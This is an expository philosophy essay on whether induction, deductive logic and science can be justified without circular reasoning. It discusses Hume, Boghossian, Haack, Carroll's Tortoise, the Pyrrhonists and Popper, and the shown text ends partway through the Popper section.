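# Whether induction, logic and science can be justified without circularity

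## What it would take to justify a method of reasoning

The justification of induction and logic is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. People use induction to generalise from what they have seen, and logic to work out what follows from what they already accept. Philosophers ask whether anyone has good grounds for trusting the most basic methods of reasoning. The question is hard because any argument for a method must itself use some method, and if the method at issue is basic enough, there may be no other to use. Ancient Greek sceptics knew the general form of this difficulty. In the eighteenth century David Hume raised it against reasoning from the past to the future, which scientists rely on whenever they expect an experiment to come out the same way twice.

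Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The rule of universal instantiation lets us infer from "all Fs are G" that any given F is G. For example, if all copper conducts electricity, then this piece of copper does. Another rule, modus ponens, lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". If a wire is copper, and copper wires conduct electricity, then the wire conducts electricity. Logicians call a rule valid when it preserves truth in every possible application.

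Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, we infer that the next piece of copper will conduct electricity because every piece tested so far has. However many pieces we have tested, the premise can be true and the conclusion false, so induction is not valid. Its defenders try to show something weaker, such as that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions, or that it is reasonable to use.

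### True, justified, certain, provable to a doubter

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, philosophers disagree about whether a justified belief is one that is more likely to be true, one that is more likely to be knowledge, or one that the believer formed responsibly.

Justification differs from truth. A gambler who picks the winning horse on a whim has a true belief but no justification for it. It also seems possible to be justified in believing something false. In an example from Fumerton's *Foundationalism*, someone can be justified in thinking that a new acquaintance is called Harry even if that is not the person's name. Some recent philosophers deny this and hold that a person with a false belief is at best excused for the mistake. Their view is awkward for induction because it implies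 that a careful forecast that failed was never justified. Most of the debate relies on the older assumption that false beliefs can be justified.

Justification also differs from certainty, at least if certainty means that no further question could disturb a belief. Jurors can have excellent reasons for a verdict and still admit that new evidence might overturn it. So proving that nobody can be certain of a method would not settle whether anyone is justified in using it.

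The distinction between being justified and being able to persuade is more contentious. Suppose a woman remembers having toast for breakfast, but she ate alone and left no crumbs. Her memory gives her a reason to believe she had toast, but it won't persuade someone who distrusts all memory. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, calls such reasons "non-suasive" because they justify the person who has them but cannot persuade a determined doubter. He thinks that our grounds for believing in other minds and an external world are non-suasive, and that our grounds for believing in logic must be too. A natural objection, which he finds in the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that anybody who considers a real reason ought to be able to recognise it as one. Boghossian replies that we cannot accept having no warrant at all for logic. Since any warrant would involve reasoning logically, he argues,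 some warrants must be unable to persuade sceptics. A sceptic can instead keep Nagel's principle and conclude that we have no warrant for logic.

### Using a rule and believing that it is valid

A five-year-old hears that the picnic is off if it rains, sees that it is raining, and concludes that the picnic is off. The child has reasoned by modus ponens without having any belief about modus ponens. Boghossian distinguishes the disposition to reason by this rule from a belief about the rule. Someone with the disposition who believes "p" and "if p, then q" tends either to believe "q" or to give up one of the other two beliefs. The belief about the rule is that whenever "p" and "if p, then q" are true, "q" has to be true. A person can have the disposition without this belief, which requires a concept of validity that the child lacks.

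Boghossian uses "justification" for beliefs and "entitlement" for the right to use a rule, so the child might be entitled to the inference without having any argument for the rule. But Boghossian also accepts a principle linking the two: we can be entitled to reason by a logical rule only if the belief that the rule preserves truth *can* be justified, even if the child has never justified it. If nobody could justify that belief, the child would not be entitled to the inference, and every conclusion that anyone has reached by the rule would lose its justification.

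Boghossian also distinguishes the activity of giving a justification from the property of being justified. Most people with reasonable beliefs have never laid out a case for them. He asks whether the belief that modus ponens is valid could be justified, regardless of whether anyone has ever given a good justification for it.

### Two kinds of circular argument

"This witness is honest. She says that she is honest, and honest people speak truly. So she is honest." This argument is premise-circular because its conclusion is also one of its premises. Boghossian calls such arguments "grossly circular" and finds two faults in them. They beg the question, since the arguer assumes the claim he was supposed to establish. And anyone allowed to assume the conclusion can "prove" any proposition, so such a proof gives no support to its conclusion.

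A rule-circular argument is one for the validity or reliability of a rule in which some step uses that very rule. Boghossian's example starts from the truth-table for "if, then", the logician's table that fixes when a conditional sentence is true. On that table "if p, then q" is false only where "p" is true and "q" is false. Now argue for modus ponens as follows:

1. Suppose that "p" is true and that "if p, then q" is true.
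2. By the truth-table, if "p" is true and "if p, then q" is true, then "q" is true.
3. So "q" is true.

The premise "modus ponens is valid" does not appear in the argument, but the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 uses modus ponens. Line 2 is a conditional, line 1 asserts its "if" part, and line 3 concludes its "then" part. Similarly, someone who argues that induction will keep working because it has worked so far uses induction to reach that conclusion.

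This argument plainly begs the question against anyone who doubts modus ponens, since that person will not accept line 3. It is less clear whether the argument is worthless for everyone else. Relying on a rule is not obviously the same as relying on a premise, and a rule-circular argument can fail to reach its conclusion, whereas a premise-circular one always reaches it. Boghossian points out that there may be no premises from which a given rule can be used to derive its own validity, so showing that a rule passes this test has some value.

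A rule-circular argument, which uses the rule it defends, doesn't show very much if bad rules can be defended the same way. Take the absurd rule that from any proposition we may infer that all snow is white. If we assume a proposition P, we can infer by the rule that all snow is white, and so conclude that if P, then all snow is white. Since P could be anything, the rule appears to preserve truth, and the only suspicious step in the argument is one use of the rule itself. Boghossian, who credits the example to Marcus Giaquinto, calls this the problem of bad company. Anyone who wants to defend rule-circular arguments must find a restriction that excludes the snow rule and allows modus ponens, and must have a reason for the restriction other than that it gives this result.

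Much of the dispute is about what a person needs in order to be justified in making an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a principle with two clauses. To be justified in believing P because of evidence E, a person must be justified in believing E and also in believing that E makes P probable. A palm-reader's client shows the appeal of the second clause. He has a short "lifeline", but with no reason to connect lines with lifespans he has no reason to expect an early death, even if the connection happened to exist. If the clause also applies to the truth-table argument, however, the person giving that argument must already be justified in thinking that lines 1 and 2 support line 3. That is close to already being justified in accepting modus ponens, so the rule-circular argument becomes premise-circular. Boghossian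 rejects a similar requirement as far too strong for inference in general. Many other philosophers reject it too, some because it leads to the regress in Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), where each step of an argument seems to need a further premise.

### The regress and its three endings

Circularity is only one way a justification can go wrong. If someone asks for the reason behind a belief, then for the reason behind that reason, and so on, the series may never end, it may return to a claim already made, or it may stop at a claim for which the person answering offers no reason.

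The Pyrrhonists, Greek sceptics who aimed to suspend judgement, turned this into a technique. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus describes five "modes", or patterns of argument, which ancient tradition credits to a sceptic named Agrippa: disagreement, infinite regress, relativity (things appear one way or another depending on who perceives them), hypothesis and circular reasoning. Sextus applies them to a dispute about something perceived. If the parties cannot settle it, they should suspend judgement. If they try to settle it with another perception, that one will need a further perception to confirm it, and so on without end. If they appeal to thought instead, thoughts are disputed as well, and confirming them takes either more thoughts, which brings back the regress, or perceptions, which makes the argument circular.

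That leaves a bare assumption, to which Sextus has several replies. The opponent may assume the opposite with equal right. Merely assuming a true claim makes it suspect, and assuming a false one gives the argument a bad foundation. And if assuming is allowed, the defender could assume the disputed claim itself. The point about suspicion is weak, since a claim can be true without a proof. The point about equal right is the serious one, because someone who simply posits modus ponens has so far given no argument against someone who posits the snow rule.

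The modes of regress, circularity and hypothesis are now called "Agrippa's trilemma". Machuca (2015) explains in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* that none of the three produces suspension of judgement on its own. Each rules out ways of escaping the other two. Machuca adds that Pyrrhonists need not believe that circular arguments and bare assumptions are bad. They can borrow those standards from their opponents, who must then deal with the result.

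In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert restated the three endings as the "Münchhausen trilemma", after the baron in the tall tales who pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. Albert applied it to every form of justification, inductive as well as deductive, and to the means of justification as well as the beliefs. But he claimed less than Sextus. He argued that nobody can reach a *certain* foundation, and he let people stop the series where they like if they are ready to reopen it to criticism. Sextus wanted to leave his opponents with no better reason for one side than for the other. Someone can accept Albert's conclusion and still call their use of modus ponens justified, which Sextus's conclusion would rule out.

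### The problem of the criterion

The regress begins from a belief that somebody already holds, while a related puzzle, also from Sextus, concerns where to begin. Suppose a forecaster wants to pick out the good methods of prediction. She checks which ones have produced true results, so she must already know which results are true. To know that, she needs observation, memory and record-keeping, and she would have to establish that these methods are good too. *The Problem of the Criterion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general problem as two questions, "Which propositions are true?" and "How can we tell which propositions are true?" It can seem that nobody can answer either without having answered the other.

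The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm brought the problem back into modern discussion. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) was tempted to say that nobody has begun to philosophise until they have faced it and seen how unappealing each solution is. He recognised three solutions. Particularists start from some truths they take themselves to know and work out criteria from them. Methodists start from a criterion and use it to decide what is true. Sceptics hold that we cannot identify truths without first having a criterion, or find a criterion without first having truths, so we can do neither. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question, including scepticism, because it assumes that there is no independent place to start.

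Chisholm sided with the particularists. He thought a methodist's criterion was sweeping and arbitrary, and the empiricist one he examined ruled out much of what people ordinarily know. His positive case amounted to little more than saying that we do know many things, which is what particularists assume. Robert Amico called the solution unacceptable for that reason. Chisholm replied that particularism at least lets us begin a reasonable account of knowledge, and he never claimed that it solved the problem.

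### Which ending each position accepts

Foundationalists hold that the series of reasons properly ends at beliefs or rules that are justified without support from others. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified together by how well they support one another, so support need not run in a line from one belief to the next. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields truths, so the series can end there even when the believer can give no further reason. Reliabilism is a form of externalism, whereas internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection. Infinitists hold that the series never ends and that this does not prevent beliefs from being justified.

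Infinitism has had few defenders since Aristotle argued against it, and the main modern one is Peter Klein. In *Infinitism*, Klein asks foundationalists what makes a belief a proper place to stop giving reasons. Suppose they answer that the belief has some special feature, such as coming from a reliable process. Klein then asks whether having that feature makes the belief more likely to be true. If the foundationalist answers "no" or "I don't know", the stopping place looks arbitrary, like that of Klein's imagined "Wednesday foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed on Wednesdays need no support. If the answer is "yes", the foundationalist has given a reason for the belief, and the series of reasons continues. Klein uses the same argument against reliabilists, whom he counts as foundationalists, and against coherentists, for whom the special feature is membership in a coherent set.

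Aristotle objected that finite minds cannot get through an endless series of reasons. Klein agrees, but says that they do not need to. A person has to give only enough reasons, and how many are enough depends on what has been seriously questioned. Certainty is impossible on this view because a further question can always be asked, but a belief can become better justified as the reasons accumulate. Klein does not fully explain what counts as enough.

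A harder objection is that if each reason only passes along support from the one behind it, it is unclear where the support comes from. Klein answers that reasoning creates support, so a belief gains some when its holder finds a reason for it, even before that reason has one of its own. Critics reply that this creates support from nothing. Infinitists may also not be the only ones who can use Klein's answer. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, argues that foundationalists can raise the credibility of a doubted belief just as well as infinitists, and that they can even allow infinite chains.

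Klein's chapter is about beliefs. Applied to a basic rule, infinitism would require an endless supply of reasons for thinking that modus ponens is valid, with no reason repeated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* formulates the ban on repetition in terms of what the reasons state: no reason may be the belief in question or contain it. An endless chain of new reasons could satisfy that ban and still be rule-circular at every link, if somebody used modus ponens to get from each reason to the next.

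To avoid this, the infinitist would also need an endless supply of rules, each supporting the one before it. The same article describes a demanding ideal of complete justification, on which every inference in the chain, when challenged, has its own infinite series of reasons. But Boghossian's puzzle assumes that modus ponens is the only underived rule, so any other rule used to support it depends on it. If that is right, no independent rule is available to support modus ponens. An infinitist about logic would have to deny that any rule is basic in this sense, or agree with Boghossian that some rule-circular arguments justify their conclusions.

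## Why induction and deduction each seem to need themselves

Boghossian's puzzle about modus ponens has an older counterpart in reasoning from experience. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked what takes people from the cases they have seen to the cases they have not. He returned to the question more briefly in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of his *Enquiry* (1748), using the example of bread. Bread has nourished us in the past, so we expect a new loaf of the same colour and consistency to nourish us too. Hume asked what reasoning, if any, leads from the claim about past bread to the claim about the new loaf. He did not dispute that people make this inference, and he thought only a fool or a madman would stop relying on experience.

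### Hume's argument step by step

Scholars still disagree about how Hume meant his argument to work. The version below is slightly adapted from the one Henderson uses in *The Problem of Induction* to sort the later replies.

1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this assumption the uniformity principle.
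2. Any argument for the uniformity principle is either demonstrative or probable.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny.
4. It is not contradictory to deny the uniformity principle.
5. So no demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle.
6. Every probable argument relies on the uniformity principle.
7. No argument can support a principle on which it relies.
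8. So no probable argument supports the uniformity principle.
9. So no argument supports the uniformity principle, and no reasoning leads from the premises of an inductive inference to its conclusion.
10. An inference is justified only if some reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. So inductive inferences are not justified.

Hume used "demonstrative" for the kind of reasoning found in geometry and arithmetic, which concerns relations between ideas and needs no observation. He used "probable" for reasoning about matters of fact, which draws on experience.

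To support step 4, Hume asks us to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, or trees that flourish in December and decay in May. These things would be astonishing, but describing them involves no contradiction. Hume put the point in terms of what we can clearly conceive, which is open to challenge, because someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may think he can conceive of a largest prime number, though there can't be one. But the argument depends only on the claim that denying uniformity involves no contradiction, and nobody has derived a contradiction from burning snow. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant accepted this claim and attacked step 3 instead. He held that reason can establish some truths about the world, including truths about causes, even though denying them would not be contradictory.

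The uniformity principle can also be validly deduced from a factual premise, such as "the laws of nature never change". But that premise covers times that nobody has observed, so it needs support from experience, and that support would be a probable argument.

Step 6 rules that out. In the *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that anyone who tries to prove by experience that the future will resemble the past must be "evidently going in a circle", because, he thought, all arguments from experience assume that resemblance. He considered the reply that bread's past effects show it has a hidden power to nourish, and that whatever has this power must nourish. Hume answered that past experience shows, at most, that those particular loaves had the power when people ate them. We can see a new loaf's colour and texture, but not its power. If the opponent says experience has shown that similar-looking things have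 similar powers, Hume asks why that should hold for the next loaf, and the exchange can go on for ever. Modern chemistry explains why bread nourishes, but expecting starch to break down tomorrow as it did today is still an inference from observed to unobserved cases.

Step 10 is a stronger claim than Hume clearly made. According to Henderson, some recent commentators read him as claiming only that reasoning does not produce our inductive beliefs, which he attributed to custom, or habit. One of Hume's examples fits that reading. A child who has burned a hand on a candle avoids candles afterwards, and Hume thought it absurd to credit the child with an intricate argument. The example is good evidence about why the child avoids candles but weaker evidence that no good argument exists, because a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it has never worked out why. Several defenders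 of induction reject step 10 and hold that people can be justified in making an inference without any argument to support it.

### Whether induction relies on one general principle

Step 1 is also open to attack. If the uniformity principle means that nature is uniform in every respect, it is false. Hume remarked that eggs look very much alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. If the principle means only that nature is uniform in some respects, it is very likely true, but it doesn't help with the loaf, because nourishment may not be one of those respects. Someone who expects the next loaf to nourish seems to rely on a more specific belief, such as that bakers still use the same ingredients.

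The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of a logical error in this argument. Even if every inductive inference relies on some assumption about the world, it doesn't follow that all of them rely on the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. If different inferences rely on different assumptions, an inductive argument for one assumption need not rely on that assumption. Samir Okasha, who has examined Sober's charge, sees a wider tension in how philosophers treat Hume. They largely agree that he described inductive reasoning badly, since people do much more than project past patterns forward. Yet many still think his sceptical argument stands, even though it starts from that description.

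This objection seriously weakens the charge of circularity in step 6, but it leaves a regress instead. The belief that bakers use the same ingredients is also about unobserved cases. We hold it because bakers have done so before, and in trusting that record we assume something else, perhaps that people mostly keep to their habits. Huber's *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* considers the general case, in which one inductive principle supports a second, which supports a third. If there are finitely many principles, the chain of support must eventually return to an earlier one, which only makes the circle larger. Infinitely many principles could avoid a circle, and Huber doesn't consider relying on them hopeless. But he thinks that the defender of induction has to show how they would work, and that the obvious proposals soon run into problems.

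Hume's argument can also be applied directly to the inference about the loaf, without the uniformity principle, as Henderson points out. There is no contradiction in the next loaf's being poisonous, so no demonstrative argument shows that it will nourish. Any argument from experience will itself go from observed to unobserved cases, and so will use some inductive rule. This version claims that every empirical defence of inductive inference must use inductive inference. That is harder to deny than step 1, but it changes the kind of circularity involved. An argument that uses a rule to defend that rule is rule-circular, and whether such arguments are always worthless is a further question.

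### Black's self-supporting argument

In 1958 the American philosopher Max Black defended an inductive argument for induction. Achinstein, one of his critics, sets out the rule and the argument. The rule, which he labels R, applies when people have examined As under a wide variety of conditions and most of them have been B. It allows us to infer that the next A we meet will probably be B. Black then applied R to its own history:

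1. People have used R in arguments with true premises under a wide variety of conditions, and in most of those arguments R succeeded.
2. So, probably, R will succeed the next time someone uses it in an argument with a true premise.

The step from line 1 to line 2 is a use of R, with "uses of R with a true premise" in place of "As" and "successful" in place of "B".

Black's argument is not premise-circular. Line 1 is a claim about the past that could have been false. If R had mostly failed, nobody could have used this argument to support R. Black did not expect to persuade people who reject every inductive argument, since they would reject this one too. He was addressing people who already use R and want to know whether its record supports it.

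Achinstein charged in 1962 that the argument is still circular. The charge has some force, because drawing the conclusion in line 2 uses R on a true premise, so whoever draws it is relying on R to lead from truth to truth in that case. But everyone who uses modus ponens relies on it in the same way, and we do not call all those arguments circular. The issue is whether the arguer must have grounds for trusting R beforehand or need only use it. Henderson reports that the philosopher James Van Cleve and other externalists take the more lenient view that the conclusion is justified as long as R is in fact reliable and the premise is justified.

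Even if they are right that using R to defend R is no fault in itself, we can still ask how much such a defence is worth. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, another of Black's critics, considered someone who defends an inductive inference by pointing to an accepted rule that it follows. He thought the obvious next question was what grounds anyone has for accepting that rule. If the black balls we have sampled from an urn all had the same taste, why should we expect the rest to taste the same, and not like quinine?

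### The counter-inductivist

Salmon also made the point with a rival rule. Counter-induction is the rule that what has happened so far will not go on happening. In Henderson's formulation, it allows us to go from "most observed As are Bs" to "it is not the case that most As are Bs". A counter-inductivist who has seen the sun rise every morning of his life concludes that it mostly doesn't, and expects darkness tomorrow. He has been wrong every day so far. When his friends ask him to defend his method, he argues:

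1. Most counter-inductive arguments have failed.
2. So it is not the case that most counter-inductive arguments fail.

His own rule takes him from line 1 to line 2, just as R took Black from its past successes to its next one. Another failure tomorrow will not trouble him, because it will add to the evidence for line 1 and so, by his standards, support his method. He can also use the rule against his friends, arguing that because induction has mostly succeeded so far, it is not the case that it mostly succeeds.

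What each method implies about its own future depends on its record:

| Method | If it has mostly succeeded | If it has mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | It will go on succeeding | It will go on failing |
| Counter-induction | It will not go on succeeding | It will not go on failing |

Induction has mostly succeeded and counter-induction has mostly failed, so each method, applied to its own record, supports its own continued use. Treating induction's better record as a reason to trust it in future is itself inductive reasoning, which is what the two sides disagree about. Henderson quotes the philosopher Marc Lange's suggestion that, since there is nothing more basic to turn to, we can reasonably ask of a fundamental form of reasoning only that it support itself, but counter-induction also meets that standard.

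A better objection is that counter-induction leads to contradictions. Suppose we draw a hundred marbles from a large bag, and 34 are red, 33 blue and 33 green. Most of the marbles drawn are not red, so by counter-induction it is not the case that most marbles in the bag are not red, which means at least half are red. By the same reasoning at least half are blue and at least half are green, which is impossible. This objection uses only arithmetic and deduction, so it is not circular. But the counter-inductivist can avoid this contradiction by applying his rule only to questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sun will rise, and his predictions will still be absurd. So deductive logic rules out only some bad inductive rules.

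### The truth-table proof of modus ponens

That last reply to the counter-inductivist relied on deduction, which many people regard as safer than induction. In *The Justification of Deduction*, Haack (1976) observed that writers on both sides of the debate about induction tended to assume either that deduction needs no justification or that logicians can easily supply one. She argued that the difficulties for induction have close parallels for deduction.

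The obvious place to look for a justification of modus ponens is the truth-table for "if A, then B":

| A | B | if A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

"A" and "if A, then B" are both true only in the top row, and there "B" is true as well. Boghossian's short version of the proof runs from these facts to the validity of the rule in three lines. Written out more fully, it has four:

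1. Suppose that "A" is true and that "if A, then B" is true.
2. By the truth-table, for any two sentences, if the first is true and the conditional joining them is true, then the second is true.
3. So if "A" is true and "if A, then B" is true, then "B" is true.
4. So "B" is true.

Line 3 follows from line 2 by universal instantiation, because it applies a general claim about all sentences to two particular ones. Line 4 follows from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens, and this step makes the proof rule-circular.

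Crossing out rows of the truth-table instead of taking that step also relies on a rule. If "A" is true, the bottom two rows drop out, and if the conditional is true, the second row drops out. This leaves only the top row, where "B" is true. The reasoning is that one of the four rows is the actual one, and it isn't any of the three we crossed out, so it is the remaining one. Logicians call this rule disjunctive syllogism, and in its simplest form it lets us infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A". But "A or B" has the same truth-table as "if not A, then B", so someone who doubts modus ponens has little reason to trust disjunctive syllogism more.

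### Haack's parallel between the two problems

Huber compares Haack's version of Hume's problem of induction with Haack's own problem about deduction. A deductive defence of induction is too strong, since it would make induction infallible, and it isn't. An inductive defence of induction is circular. An inductive defence of deduction is too weak, since it shows only that valid arguments usually preserve truth, and a deductive defence of deduction is circular.

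The two charges of circularity are correct, as Huber agrees, but the other two charges are less secure. A deductive proof that induction *usually* succeeds would not be too strong to justify induction, but we cannot give such a proof from the information we have. An inductive defence of deduction need not conclude only that valid arguments usually preserve truth. Suppose that no deductively valid argument we have been able to check has had true premises and a false conclusion. The rule that takes us from "all observed Fs are G" to "all Fs are G" then lets us conclude that no deductively valid argument ever does.

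Huber concedes that his argument still falls short in another respect. It supports only the claim that modus ponens never in fact leads from truth to falsehood, whereas logicians claim that it *could not* do so. Examining cases cannot establish the stronger claim, because each case shows only what did happen. Haack's charge of weakness survives in this form. Applying the conclusion also requires deduction. Someone who has learned by induction that all inferences of a certain form preserve truth must still deduce that a new inference of that form does so. This doesn't make Huber's argument circular, but a person who had no right to reason deductively could do very little with its conclusion.

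### Modus morons

Haack's sharpest argument concerns what a circular proof can achieve. Varzi discusses it in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of the book in which Haack reprinted the paper. Haack compares modus ponens with an invalid rule that she calls modus morons, which lets us infer "A" from "B" and "if A, then B". For example, it lets us infer that it rained from "the street is wet" and "if it rained, the street is wet". That conclusion may be false, because a burst water main could have wet the street. Logic textbooks call this mistake affirming the consequent. People often make it, whereas they don't often reason by Giaquinto's rule about white snow.

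Someone who reasons by modus morons can defend the rule as follows:

1. Suppose that "B" is true and that "if A, then B" is true.
2. Then, if "B" is true, "if A, then B" is true.
3. By the truth-table, if "A" is true, then, if "B" is true, "if A, then B" is true.
4. So "A" is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are correct, since a conditional whose second part is true is always true. Line 3 has the form "if P, then Q", where P is the claim that "A" is true and Q is the whole of line 2. So the arguer infers P from Q and "if P, then Q". This inference uses modus morons, just as the last step in the proof of modus ponens used modus ponens.

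The last step of this proof is invalid, while the last step of the other is valid. But as Varzi explains, this difference cannot make one proof better than the other, because the proofs were supposed to settle whether each rule is valid. If the proof of modus ponens counts in favour of modus ponens, the proof of modus morons counts equally in favour of modus morons. Haack's objection is that such proofs fail to distinguish good rules from bad ones.

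We can show in other ways that modus morons is a bad rule. The truth-table guarantees lines 2 and 3 whatever sentences we choose, so neither line depends on the supposition in line 1. Anyone who uses the rule can therefore prove that any sentence is true, including both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". That is a good reason to give up the rule, and it doesn't depend on whether the rule can be used in its own defence. It also doesn't restore the truth-table proof's advantage. Logicians can show that, in the standard logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not", modus ponens never lets us prove every sentence, but their proof uses modus ponens.

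Haack returned to the subject forty years after the paper appeared, in reply to critics who had traced the difference between modus ponens and modus morons to the meaning of "if". She agreed that modus morons would wreck any logical system and said she had never thought it a good rule. Her argument requires only that modus morons be plainly bad and have the same kind of circular proof as modus ponens. Michael Dummett, who published a paper with the same title while hers was waiting to appear, argued that people who already accept deduction need only an explanation of why it works. Haack doubted that this helps, because someone who already accepted modus morons could offer a circular explanation too.

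### What the Tortoise would not do

Lewis Carroll had raised a different difficulty about modus ponens eighty years earlier. His dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* opens after the famous race, with Achilles sitting on the Tortoise's back. The Tortoise offers to describe another race-course, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps, though it really has infinitely many. It then dictates part of the first proof in Euclid's geometry, which in plainer words runs:

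- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who do not yet have to accept Z. One grants that Z follows but doesn't accept A and B. The other accepts A and B but not the hypothetical claim "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise takes the second reader's position and asks Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

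Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical. It agrees, provided that he writes the claim in his notebook, where they call it C. Achilles thinks he has won, since anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, which someone might fail to see: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant this too, and writes it down as D. The Tortoise now accepts A, B, C and D, but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Logic would "take you by the throat". The Tortoise answers that whatever Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so they add E. The narrator leaves, and returns months later to find Achilles still writing. By the Tortoise's count, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

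Carroll added no moral to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, and nobody published a reply in his lifetime. Most philosophers now think that Achilles went wrong at the start, when he agreed to supply the rule as a missing premise. Once C is in the notebook, he has a longer argument, from A, B and C to Z, but someone still has to draw its conclusion. Adding D only makes the argument longer again. However many premises a person accepts, at some point they have to make an inference, and accepting another statement is not making an inference. As Henderson notes, the Tortoise is happy to accept a premise stating the rule but won't use the rule. The American philosopher Saul Kripke later drew on the story to question whether anyone could choose to adopt a basic logical rule.

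None of this shows that Z fails to follow from A and B. If A and B are true, the sides of the triangle are equal whether or not the Tortoise admits it. Carroll's story suggests an argument that no argument can be logically valid, which Chapman (2006) rejects as unsound in *Logic and the limits of explanation*. Chapman also follows Boghossian in holding that people can be entitled to an inference without knowing that its rule is sound. On that view, the Tortoise did not need C, and a rule-circular proof of modus ponens does not beg the question, because the person giving it need not already accept that modus ponens is valid.

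Haack's problem would remain even if everybody accepted this answer to Carroll. The Tortoise's refusal would block any rule, good or bad, because it will not draw conclusions from the statements it accepts. Haack's reasoner draws conclusions readily, but by a bad rule. He too can say that he simply uses his rule and needs no premise stating it, so this defence does not favour modus ponens over his rule. Likewise, even if somebody found a satisfactory way to tell good rules from bad ones and used it to show that modus ponens is good, the Tortoise could accept that result and still decline to infer Z.

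The two problems are also separate for induction. Carroll's story gives us a reason not to treat the uniformity principle as an unstated premise in our reasoning about bread, which is the view that makes Hume's step 1 most tempting. We can use an inductive rule to infer that the next loaf will nourish us without first accepting that nature is uniform, just as a child can conclude that the picnic is off without a statement of modus ponens. But a counter-inductivist, who expects the next loaf to be poisonous, doesn't need a premise stating his rule either, so we still need a reason to use our rule rather than his.

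## The view that no justification is available or needed

Some philosophers think that nobody will ever find a reason to use induction rather than counter-induction. They disagree about how to respond. The Pyrrhonists suspended judgement. Hume went on predicting as before because he thought he had no choice, and Karl Popper argued that scientists had never needed induction. Another proposal, about logic, is that people who call a rule valid are not stating a fact, so they have nothing to justify.

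### Living by appearances

Pyrrhonism was more a skill than a doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) describes it as the ability to oppose every argument with an equally strong one. People with this skill gave up beliefs about philosophical, scientific and theoretical matters, and some interpreters think they gave up all beliefs.

Ancient critics objected that a person without beliefs could not act. Sextus replied that sceptics act on how things appear. They accept that honey seems sweet but suspend judgement about whether it is sweet by nature. They eat when hungry, follow local laws and practise the crafts they have learned. Popkin (2022), in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism by Sextus Empiricus*, sums this up as following natural inclinations and customs without judging them right or wrong.

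Sextus accepted one kind of inference from experience, in which smoke reminds us of fire because we have seen the two together. He objected to inferring things that nobody could ever observe, such as a soul from the movements of a body. He also denied that induction could prove a general claim, since anyone who reviews only some cases may miss an exception, and nobody can review them all.

A Pyrrhonist who smells smoke and runs out of the house is hard to distinguish from someone who believes that the house is on fire. If the Pyrrhonist does have that belief, we can ask Hume's question about its grounds. If not, the Pyrrhonist still has expectations, and we can ask whether those are better than the counter-inductivist's, though Sextus would suspend judgement about that too.

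### Hume on custom

Hume thought that no argument could make people give up their everyday expectations. Someone who has always found flame hot and now sees a flame will expect heat. In a passage Henderson quotes, Hume compares this expectation to the love we feel for people who help us, and says both are instincts that reasoning can neither produce nor prevent. So the lack of an argument for induction does not change how people act. "Nature will always maintain her rights," Hume wrote. He suspected that instinct serves us better than reasoning would, because reasoning is slow and often mistaken.

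Hume didn't regard all expectations as equally good. The *Treatise* contains rules for judging causes and effects. One of them is that if two similar things have different effects, the cause must lie in some difference between them. Hume also allowed that a single careful experiment can reveal a cause. Although one case cannot create a habit, he explained that we already have a more general habit, built up over millions of cases, of expecting like objects in like circumstances to have like effects.

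This explains why people reason inductively, but it is much weaker as a defence of their doing so. Popper, borrowing an example from Bertrand Russell, imagined someone whose habits do not follow inductive rules. If the only support for induction is that our minds work that way, we can call this person's thinking unusual but not bad. Ordinary habits also conflict. After five heads in a row, some people feel that tails is due and others expect a sixth head. Hume's rules might help us choose between them, but by his own account the rules rest on habit too.

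### Popper's science without induction

Popper agreed with Hume that nobody can justify induction. In the 1930s he proposed that science consists of bold guesses and attempts to refute them. Scientists deduce a prediction from a theory and compare it with what they observe. If the prediction fails, they can reject the theory by modus tollens, the rule that "if p, then q" and "not q" together imply "not p". One black swan refutes "all swans are white", though no number of white swans proves it. Popper called a theory "corroborated" when it had survived severe tests, but he denied that this made it true or even probable.

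Popper's model was Einstein. Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Einstein predicted from general relativity that the sun would bend passing starlight, and that eclipse expeditions measured the bending in 1919. Popper admired him for putting the theory at risk.

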